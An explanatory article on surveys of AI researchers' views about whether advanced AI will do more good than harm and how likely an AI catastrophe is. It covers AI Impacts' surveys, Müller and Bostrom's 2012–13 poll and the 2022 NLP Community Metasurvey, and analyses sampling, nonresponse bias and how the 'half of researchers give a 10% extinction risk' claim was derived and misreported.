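# What surveys of AI researchers say about whether AI will do more good than harm, and how to read them

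## What "net positive" can mean and how such surveys work

Since 2012 several groups have asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines might match people at all kinds of work, whether that would be good or bad for humanity, and how likely it is to end in disaster. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the newest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

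The series has found both optimism about advanced AI and concern that it could be catastrophic. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In December 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. These figures come from different rounds, but AI Impacts saw the same pattern in the 2023 answers alone, writing that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

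A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give catastrophe a 10% chance. For example, a computer-vision researcher asked to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI might answer as follows: 25% extremely good, 35% good, 15% roughly neutral, 15% bad and 10% extremely bad, by which she means something like extinction. Good outcomes get 60% and bad ones 25%, so she belongs to the majority who expect more good than harm. She also belongs to the half who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

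Whether she would call AI "net positive" also depends on how much each outcome matters to her. Suppose she scores an extremely good future at +10, a good one at +3, a neutral one at 0 and a bad one at −3. Weighted by her probabilities, those four add up to +3.1. If she thinks extinction is as bad as the best future is good (−10), her total is +2.1, so she would call AI net positive. If she thinks it is ten times as bad (−100), her total is −6.9. With the same probabilities, her total turns negative once she scores extinction below −31.

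AI Impacts collects probabilities but not scores. A "net optimist" in its results gives more probability to good outcomes than to bad, and a "net pessimist" does the reverse. We can't tell from either label whether the person thinks AI is worth the risk.

### Five questions under one label

People use "net positive" when answering at least five different questions, and a researcher can answer yes to one and no to another.

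"Net positive" can mean that the field has done more good than harm so far. This judgement weighs past benefits, such as translation software and medical imaging, against past harms, such as surveillance and automated spam. It leaves out possible future harms such as human extinction. The NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (software that handles human language), asked respondents whether their own field had been net positive in this sense.

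Some surveys ask whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Respondents have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each benefit and risk, and usually what time frame to consider, but they report only which side is greater. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers a question of this kind in a survey published in 2025. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a narrower question, also in 2025. According to Portfolio, it asked whether AI's effect on the United States would be positive over the next twenty years, which leaves out the rest of the world and everything after the 2040s.

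Surveys can also ask whether good long-run outcomes are more likely than bad ones, which the five-way division of 100% measures. The online publication Cybernews used a coarser version in its October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, published on the Romanian site Playtech, respondents rated AI's expected long-term effect on humanity on a single scale from very good to extremely negative. The imagined researcher would probably choose something like "fairly good", and the survey would not record her 10%.

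Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on what counts as one. AI Impacts' wording is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures in which people survive but are no longer in control. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction. In a survey of 272 experts cited by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, catastrophe meant mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. A single very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. Headlines use the same word for both outcomes, but the probabilities measure very different things.

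The last question is whether development should go faster or slower. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper on the 2023 survey, rightly list it as a separate topic, because it concerns what people should do, and probabilities alone do not settle that. Our researcher might want a slower pace because she hopes the extra time would lower her 10% to 5%. A colleague with identical probabilities might want a faster pace because he thinks delay would do nothing for safety and people would die whom new medicines could have saved.

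| Question | Surveys that include it |
|---|---|
| Has the field done good so far? | NLP Community Metasurvey (2022) |
| Do benefits outweigh risks? | University College London (2025); Pew (2025), for the United States over twenty years |
| Are good long-run outcomes likelier than bad? | AI Impacts survey (all rounds); Cybernews (2026), as a single rating |
| How probable is a catastrophe? | AI Impacts survey; the 272-expert survey, with a much lower bar |
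| Faster or slower? | AI Impacts survey (2023 and 2024); Cybernews (2026) |

### Two milestones: HLMI and full automation of labour

In the five-outcome question, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, then say how they expect things to turn out. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents also assume that human science continues without major disruption. Their answers are therefore about a world with HLMI, not about chatbots or the next few years as such. How remote that world seems depends on whether a respondent expects HLMI in 2030, say, or in a century.

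The second milestone, full automation of labour, comes when people could build machines to do every job better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording doesn't require deployment. Under that wording, a world where machines could do every job would count as fully automated even if employers had not yet bought any of them.

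High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor should nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. But before respondents are asked about full automation, they estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. The HLMI question isn't preceded by these questions, and it alone asks respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. If people give different dates for the two milestones, it is hard to tell whether they consider them different events or are reacting to different descriptions of the same event.

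### From a list of names to a percentage

Every survey starts from a sampling frame, the list of people the organisers can choose to invite. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts took people who had recently published papers at six venues and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. In 2023 it was 15% counting everyone who entered any answer, and 14% counting only those who reached the last question.

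A low response rate is a warning sign, but it does not by itself make a result wrong. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who do not. Suppose a survey is sent to 20,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI. If 20% of the worried half and 10% of the unworried half reply, there will be 2,000 worried respondents and 1,000 unworried ones. The response rate is 15%, and two-thirds of respondents are worried, compared with half of the people contacted. If both halves had replied at 15%, the response rate would have been the same and the result would have been correct.

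In general, the error from nonresponse equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between the average answer of those who did and the average view of those who did not. The organisers know the share but can almost never observe the gap, so arguments about nonresponse tend to go on for a long time. In a comment on Grace's forum post about the 2023 survey, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a user named lilly argued that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had.

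Organisers try in advance to reduce the differences between researchers who reply and those who do not. AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, paid participants $50, and sent many reminders. It also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied, to see whether some groups were missing. This can reveal a shortage of women or people who studied in Asia, for example, but not what the people who did not reply think about extinction.

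People can also start a survey and then skip a question or quit partway through, which statisticians call item nonresponse. Readers can easily mistake a low answer count for this. AI Impacts shows most of its questions to a random 5–50% of respondents to fit more questions into a short survey, so a low count usually means that few people saw the question.

Random assignment can also detect framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. To date milestones, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years (in how many years will the chance reach 50%?). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities (what is the chance within 20 years?). A person with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. Since chance alone decided who got which version, any large and consistent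 difference between the halves must come from the wording.

Comparisons between separate surveys lack that protection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience had chosen to come, the question had gained a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, people ticked ranges instead of typing numbers, and more than two years had passed. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the audience's answers and the researchers' answers.

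A writer can summarize the same survey answers in several ways, and can choose a figure that sounds more frightening or more reassuring. Suppose five people give extinction a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The median, the middle answer when they are put in order, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is 17.6%. If the highest answer rose from 60% to 95%, the mean would rise to 24.6% and the median would stay at 5%. The writer could also report that two people in five give a chance of 10% or more.

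Forecast dates take more steps to calculate. Each respondent in the 2023 survey gave three year-and-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards certainty over time, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and found the year at which the average crossed 50%. That year is the midpoint of an averaged forecast. It is often reported as the median researcher's forecast, but it may differ from the date the middle respondent would give.

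### Who counts as an AI researcher

AI researchers have no licence or professional register, so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts as one. AI Impacts counts people who have published in any of six venues: five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, JMLR. Most of the venues are conferences because machine-learning researchers publish mostly there. Anyone can check this rule, which makes it better in that respect than a list of people the organisers regard as experts. But it has the odd effect of including a first-year doctoral student with one co-authored paper while excluding an engineer who trains the most advanced models at a large company and published nothing that year.

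The second case matters more than it used to. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the venues on the list. The method therefore probably reaches too few of the people who work most closely with the newest models.

Other studies approach company staff directly, but reach fewer people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who either worked at a frontier company or had published at a top venue on AI systems that improve AI systems. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented,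 according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

Safety specialists, who work on keeping AI systems under control, complicate any survey. They have usually thought harder about catastrophe than other researchers have, and many chose the work because they already feared one. Their estimates are therefore better considered than most, but come from a more self-selected group. They also know each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them "a small world". They may have little effect on the results of a broad survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which Grace treats as a rough ceiling on the specialists' share.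 But they could be most of the sample in a survey of a few dozen people recruited through friends.

Surveys also differ on whether they include people who apply AI in another field, such as a radiologist who co-writes a paper on software for reading scans. She would qualify for the Cybernews survey, which according to Playtech admitted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including preprints (papers posted before peer review). AI Impacts would invite her only if the paper had appeared at one of the six venues. She may know more than a conference author about what AI does in a hospital, but less about how the methods are likely to develop.

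One way around the problem is to treat the groups separately. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. But the people on a better list of AI researchers would still be there for their skill at AI research. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their own respondents may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape what AI does.

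## The first surveys, 2012 to 2022, and the claim that half of researchers see a 10% extinction risk

Researchers polled their colleagues about AI's dangers long before 2012, but only in small or specialised groups. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a prominent AI researcher, questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

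### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed among a wider group of experts. Bostrom was also writing *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people, and they told recipients in the invitation letter that the results would go into it.

The pair invited about 550 people from four groups. One group came from a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and another from two Oxford meetings in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The pair had organised or hosted all three events. The other two groups were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

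Müller and Bostrom asked an early form of the five-outcome question, in which the worst option was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Their definition of HLMI was less demanding than the one AI Impacts later used, since machines only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The table shows the average answers.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
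|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| General intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

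Overall, respondents put the probability of a good outcome at 52% and a bad one at 31%. The 31%, which Müller and Bostrom presented as the view of "the experts", depended heavily on which experts they asked. People from the conferences put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18% or 24% on average, depending on the conference, while the Greek researchers put it at 6% and the most-cited authors at 8%.

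Müller and Bostrom described this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which is odd because, by their own account, the vast majority of people at the general intelligence meetings did technical work. A simpler explanation is that the two more worried groups had chosen to attend conferences on general AI and its consequences. Many of them also knew who was running the survey, which Müller and Bostrom think partly explains their higher response rate. The conference-goers made up 36% of those invited and 68% of those who replied.

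This raised the overall average for existential catastrophe to 18%. It would have been about 12% if each group had counted in proportion to the number of people invited. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors together averaged about 7%. I would not treat 7% as the true figure for the field either, because it rests on 55 replies and nine in ten of the Greek association's members did not answer.

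Some people didn't respond because they objected to the survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the Thessaloniki conference, told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. Müller and Bostrom compared these three people's dates for HLMI with those of earlier respondents and found no sign that non-respondents expected it later, though they admitted that three people were too few for a confident judgement. They did not report how the three had answered the question about good and bad outcomes, so the check can't show whether worried people were more likely to reply.

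### Conference authors in 2016 and 2022

In both 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, rather than choosing people by which meetings they had attended. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 replied, about 21%. For the next round, it randomly divided everyone who had published at the two conferences in 2021 between its own survey and another team's, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It found addresses for about 4,271 of the people assigned to its survey, and 738 of them, or 17%, replied between June and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

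AI Impacts asked almost the same question about long-run outcomes as Müller and Bostrom had, but gave "human extinction" as its example of an extremely bad outcome. The averages for the two rounds and the medians for 2022 were as follows.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 20% |
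| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 5% |

(The medians add up to only 60% because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.)

The 2016 average of 9% for extremely bad outcomes is half of Müller and Bostrom's overall 18%, and close to the averages for the Greek researchers and most-cited authors in their survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys defined HLMI differently, but it suggests that the conference groups had raised the overall figure in the earlier survey.

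Between 2016 and 2022, respondents became more pessimistic on average, though they still expected more good than harm. The average probability they gave to a good outcome fell from 57% to 50%, while the average for a bad outcome rose from 23% to 31%. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, while the median for an extremely good one fell from 20% to 10%. This suggests that the most worried respondents had become more worried or more numerous, while those in the middle had hardly changed their views.

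The 5% median is the middle respondent's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, not the share of researchers who expect one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out that it would be much less alarming if only 5% of researchers expected a disaster. Opinions varied widely. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it a 0% chance.

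In 2019, between the two rounds, Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from the same two conferences to take a survey and got 524 replies. The median probability given for an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%. AI Impacts warns that much of the data is not directly comparable because Zhang's team changed the definition of HLMI and many of the questions, so the lower median isn't good evidence that worry dipped in 2019 and then recovered.

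### The two extinction questions of 2022

"Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" leaves open how bad an outcome has to be to count. One respondent might include a century of dictatorship, and another only the death of everyone. Grace (2022) says in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the wording came to seem ambiguous to her, so she added two questions that mentioned extinction explicitly.

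The general extinction question asked how probable it was that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The loss-of-control question asked how probable it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would do so. AI Impacts gave each question to a different random part of the sample. As Grace and colleagues later reported, 149 people answered the general question, with a median of 5%, and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, with a median of 10%. (The 25% who answered 0% did so on the five-outcome question, so that share should not be attached to either of these.)

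The two medians are in the wrong order. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction; someone could also use an obedient system to build a weapon, for example. A person who answered both questions consistently could not give the narrower event the higher probability. Grace herself called the result weird.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. One is the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging a specific, vivid story to be more likely than a vague one that includes it. Many people can picture "we lose control of the machines" more easily than "AI advances cause extinction". The other explanation is chance, since different people answered each question.

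Chance could easily have produced this difference, because people tend to type round numbers. If 52% of one group answer 10% or more and the rest answer 5% or less, the median is at least 10%. If only 48% of another group answer 10% or more, and the rest again answer 5% or less, the median is at most 5%. A gap of four percentage points is enough to double the median, and it would not be unusual with about 150 people in each group. So I don't think the survey shows that researchers consider loss of control more dangerous than AI in general. It does suggest that the median opinion was somewhere around 5% to 10%.

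Grace also inferred that people had not merely been using "extremely bad" for ordinary disasters, since they gave roughly the same answers when the new questions named extinction explicitly. This seems reasonable, but the new wording also covers disempowerment, which respondents to later rounds and their critics have interpreted in different ways.

### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

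The 10% median reached a much larger audience the following spring. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the harms of social media and AI, gave a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco. Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma* dates the talk to 9 March 2023. According to a transcript on The Singju Post, Harris told the audience that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance "that humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He then asked whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of going down.

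Two weeks later, Harris and Raskin wrote an essay for the *New York Times* with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) opened with the same aeroplane comparison. They wrote that over 700 leading academics and company researchers had been asked about AI risk in 2022, and that half of those surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems.

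Harris's phrase about "our inability to control AI" shows that the claim comes from the loss-of-control question. That question had 162 answers, which confirms the commonly cited figure of about 160. A median of 10% means that at least 81 of the 162 answered 10% or more and at least 81 answered 10% or less. Someone who wanted to reassure an audience could therefore have said, just as truthfully, that half of the respondents put the chance at no more than 10%.

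In the talk, Harris spoke only of extinction, although the question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. He spoke of "AI researchers" when he was describing a random subset of the 17% who had replied. He also did not mention that another subset of the same sample, asked about extinction from AI of any kind, had given a median of 5%.

The essay by Harari and colleagues restored the mention of disempowerment, in brackets, but it attributed the result to more than 700 people, roughly the number who replied to any part of the survey, and again gave no response rate. It also left out loss of control, so its description fits the general extinction question. For that question the claim is narrowly false, because there were 149 answers with a median of 5%, which means fewer than half can have said 10% or more. Logically, anyone who gives loss of control a 10% chance should give AI in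 general at least as much, and one could defend the essay on those grounds, but the people who answered the general question did not give that answer.

The original publication is partly to blame. The essay linked to AI Impacts' August 2022 results page, which gave the response rate and the fact that only "a subset" of participants had received the extinction questions, but not how many, so a reader looking for a number would have found 738. Grace later conceded that the write-up of the 2022 survey was terse.

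The small number of answers matters less than critics of the claim sometimes suggest. The 162 people who answered were 22% of those who replied to the survey and about 4% of those invited. Most of the drop from 738 replies to 162 answers came from random assignment, which only makes the result less precise. The earlier drop, from 4,271 invitations to 738 replies, came from nonresponse, which can also bias the result. With 162 answers, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, compared with a little under four for 738. So "half" could fairly be read as "somewhere between 42% and 58%" of the kind of people who reply to such surveys. The views of people who don't reply are more uncertain.

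### Grace's reply

In a methods FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, Grace responded to the complaint that only a handful of people had answered questions about extinction. She replied that everyone was asked about such outcomes in more than one way, through the five-outcome question, with its "extremely bad" option, and one of several versions of the extinction question. In the 2023 survey, 97% of those who answered anything answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered some version of the extinction question. The median answers were all 5% or 10%. She argued that looking only at the number of respondents to one version misses the thousands who answered the others.

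This is a strong answer for 2023, the round her figures describe. She adds that the other rounds were very similar, but 2022 differed enough in this respect that not all of the reply applies to it.

All participants in the 2022 survey received the five-outcome question, and 559 answered it, compared with 162 for the loss-of-control question. Of those 559, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to a long-run outcome as bad as extinction. Someone who wanted to repeat Harris's statistic could have cited this result instead. Critics are wrong if they think the finding that nearly half see such a risk depends on the smaller group that answered the loss-of-control question.

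AI Impacts put the explicit extinction questions to only part of the 2022 sample. The two versions together had 311 answers, or 42% of those who replied, compared with 95% in 2023. Many 2022 respondents' only recorded answer about extinction is therefore to the question Grace had found too ambiguous. That question also leaves out loss of control, and respondents had to assume that HLMI exists. Someone who thought HLMI would probably never arrive could consistently give a high answer to that question and a low one to the extinction questions. The agreement between the medians supports the broad finding that the middle respondent gave something like extinction at least a 5% chance. It can't support Harris's more specific claim about why humans would go extinct, because only 162 people answered a question about the cause.

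The 2022 survey also has a larger gap in its answers than the 2023 survey. Of the 738 people who replied in 2022, 179 have no answer to the five-outcome question in the published results. AI Impacts notes that some replies were partial, so many of these people had probably stopped early. AI Impacts can show that the 2023 median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out had been unworried. The 2022 result is more sensitive to missing answers. If all 179 would have answered below 10%, the share at 10% or more falls from 48% to 36%, and if all of them would have answered 10% or more, it rises to 61%. Neither extreme is likely, and people can abandon surveys for reasons unrelated to their views.

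None of this deals with the 83% who never replied. AI Impacts took some precautions in 2022. It usually offered payment, as it did again in 2023, and Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. If people worried about AI were replying because they recognised the institute, invitations with its logo should have drawn more replies. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and says that it was not a careful experiment.

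Zach Stein-Perlman helped to analyse the survey. In a forum discussion, *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), he wrote that he did not think the team had data on selection bias and could not think of a good way to measure it. Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey with Zhang, suggested collecting demographic details of the people who had not replied, as his own team had done. AI Impacts did this in 2023, but Harris's version of the 2022 result was already circulating by then.

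## The 2022 survey of language-technology researchers on their own field

AI Impacts asks about good and bad outcomes in a future with HLMI. In May and June 2022, a team based mainly at New York University and the University of Washington instead asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether their own field was good for the world. Nearly nine in ten thought it was. More than a third thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war.

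Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported the survey's results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They called it the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements about the field and then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The team borrowed the idea from a series of surveys of philosophers by other philosophers.

### Who answered

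The survey targeted everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the requirement, and the published results cover only that group, about 5% of the target population.

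That 5% is not a response rate, unlike AI Impacts' 17% in the same year, because AI Impacts wrote to a list of named people, whereas Michael's team mostly advertised. They tweeted, emailed the ACL's members, posted in Slack channels and on WeChat, and handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to some of the most prolific authors, and promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. In LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, sent to a mailing list for linguists, the team asked readers to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw any of this and declined.

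Respondents were more likely than ACL members overall to live in the United States (58% compared with 35%) and less likely to live in Asia or the Pacific (8% compared with 26%). The largest share (37%) heard about the survey through Twitter, and almost three-quarters worked in academia.

Michael and colleagues decided not to reweight the answers to correct for this imbalance, which seems right. They had about ten respondents from China, and counting each of them three times would mostly have magnified the effect of which ten people happened to reply. But the imbalance could matter, because 61% of Americans and 31% of Europeans agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language.

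### Good for the world, and possibly catastrophic

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. They had no neutral option but could decline to take a side, for example by calling the question ill-posed. The percentages exclude people who declined and count weak agreement as agreement.

In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that "On net, NLP research has had a positive impact on the world," and 87% agreed that continuing the research would have a positive net impact. And 36% agreed that AI systems, including machine learning ones, could plausibly make decisions that lead before 2100 to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

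At least 23% of the respondents who took a side on both of the last two statements must have agreed with both. Out of every 100, 87 expect NLP's future impact to be good and 36 think the catastrophe is plausible. Even if all 13 who don't expect a good impact are among those 36, the other 23 must be among the 87 optimists.

Michael and colleagues report an overlap of 23%, but it can't be the minimum in this calculation, because that would require all the pessimists about NLP's future to think the catastrophe plausible. In the survey, 60% of the pessimists did, along with 32% of the optimists. The overlap should therefore be 32% of 87, or 28%. (Adding 60% of 13, or 8%, gives the overall 36%.) Most likely, the 23% is a share of all 327 respondents, including those who took no side on one of the statements, while the 28% is a share of those who took a side on both. In that case, about 75 people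 held both views.

Pessimists about NLP were nearly twice as likely as optimists to think a catastrophe was plausible. But there were so few pessimists that optimists still made up nearly four in five of the people who thought so.

Michael and colleagues suggest that this group may have thought the catastrophe possible but unlikely, or thought the benefits large enough to outweigh it. Another explanation is that one statement is about NLP research, while the other is about AI and machine learning systems of every kind. Someone who works on translation software could think her field does good and still worry about automated weapons, without weighing one against the other. So the overlap doesn't measure how many researchers think AI is worth a risk of catastrophe.

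Respondents' comments show that they also had very different catastrophes in mind. The conference version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports that some thought it ridiculous that AI could start a nuclear war, because nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that if tensions between countries were already high, a mistake by an AI system acting as one minor indicator could be enough. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the team, mentions weapons launches caused by systems failing in situations unlike those they had trained on. Some respondents objected to the phrase "decisions made by AI" because people are responsible for what such systems do. Others said they would have agreed with a statement about something milder than nuclear war, so the 36% probably leaves out some people with serious worries.

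That 36% may reflect two kinds of worry. People who thought the catastrophe plausible were somewhat more likely to think artificial general intelligence an important concern, which fits a fear of very capable machines. But Michael and colleagues also found that the catastrophe view tended to group with the views that most NLP research is dubious and that much of the work on explaining models is on the wrong track, which fits a fear of unreliable machines that people trust too much. Neither pattern was strong. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%), which Michael and colleagues think may reflect the harm that existing systems have done to these groups.

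### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

At the end of each part of the survey, respondents predicted what share of the target population would agree with each statement, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the predictions using the midpoint of each band.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
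| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | 30 too high |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% | 29 too low |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 23 too low |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | 19 too low |
| NLP's past impact is good | 89% | 73% | 16 too low |
| NLP's future impact is good | 87% | 71% | 16 too low |
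| AI could plausibly cause a nuclear-level catastrophe | 36% | 37% | 1 too high |

The largest error was about scaling, the idea that bigger models trained on more data will be enough. Respondents expected about half of their colleagues to agree with this, but only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suspect that enthusiasts for scaling were more prominent in public discussion. They similarly suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in what people hear about the topics of the two impact statements.

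Part of these errors could also come from respondents not knowing what their colleagues think. Someone who doesn't know will tend to choose a band near the middle, which pulls the average prediction towards 50% and makes it too low for popular views and too high for unpopular ones. Because the top band counts as 90%, a prediction for a statement with 89% agreement can be at most one point too high. The 16-point errors on the impact statements could come from ignorance alone, even if nobody wrongly believed the field was gloomy. The result on dubious research is harder to explain this way, because the average prediction was on the wrong side of 50%.

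Some of the predictions may have been more accurate than they looked. Respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 authors, but Michael and colleagues could compare the predictions only with the answers of the 327 who took part. For example, 82% of the academics agreed that private companies have too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. If the sample had too many academics, a prediction that looked too low may have been about right for the whole field. This can't explain the result on neighbouring sciences, because even among respondents from industry, 68% agreed, which is higher than the average prediction of 53%.

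Individual researchers' predictions were less accurate than the averages suggest. Michael and colleagues grouped respondents by how confident they were in their predictions. The slightly confident group did best, missing by 18.5 points on average, and the completely confident group did worst, missing by 20.9. Going by the published results for all 32 statements, someone who chose the middle band every time would have missed by about 17. The team had picked topics on which people publicly disagreed, which makes "about half" an unusually good guess. Even so, a researcher's claim that most of the field believes something is weak evidence, however confident the researcher sounds.

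The averaged predictions were better, but still off by about 12 points. An average can also be accurate even when many individual predictions are not. On whether governments should regulate NLP, the average prediction of 35% agreement was close to the actual 41%, but 31% of respondents had predicted that fewer than one in five would agree. So the near-perfect average prediction on catastrophe doesn't show that most researchers knew how common the view was.

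According to one theory, answers that turn out more popular than people expect are more likely to be correct. This rule would lend some support to the two impact statements but not to the catastrophe statement. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but decline to rely on it. It works best on factual questions where a minority knows the answer, and its record on predictions is mixed. It is also hard to see who the well-informed minority could be on NLP's effects over the coming decades.

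### What agreement leaves out

The 89% includes both people who think NLP has transformed the world for the better and people who think "depends, leaning positive". Michael and colleagues told respondents to choose a side even if they leaned only slightly towards it, and warn that readers may easily miss how many agreed only weakly.

The word "plausible" in the catastrophe statement is also ambiguous. Suppose three researchers put the probability of such a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 60%. All three might agree that it is plausible, or the first might disagree because she takes the word to mean "fairly likely". The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed, and the survey provides no way to convert it into a probability. It also can't be compared with the answers to AI Impacts' extinction questions, which ask for the probability of a different and mostly worse event.

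Improve the News' *Survey* ran under a headline saying that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe. The headline overstates the result, since a person can think something plausible without fearing it, and the researchers all came from one branch of AI. Even Samuel Bowman, a member of the survey team, later gave the sample as 480 rather than 327, in a passage that Bausch (2023) quoted on a blog.

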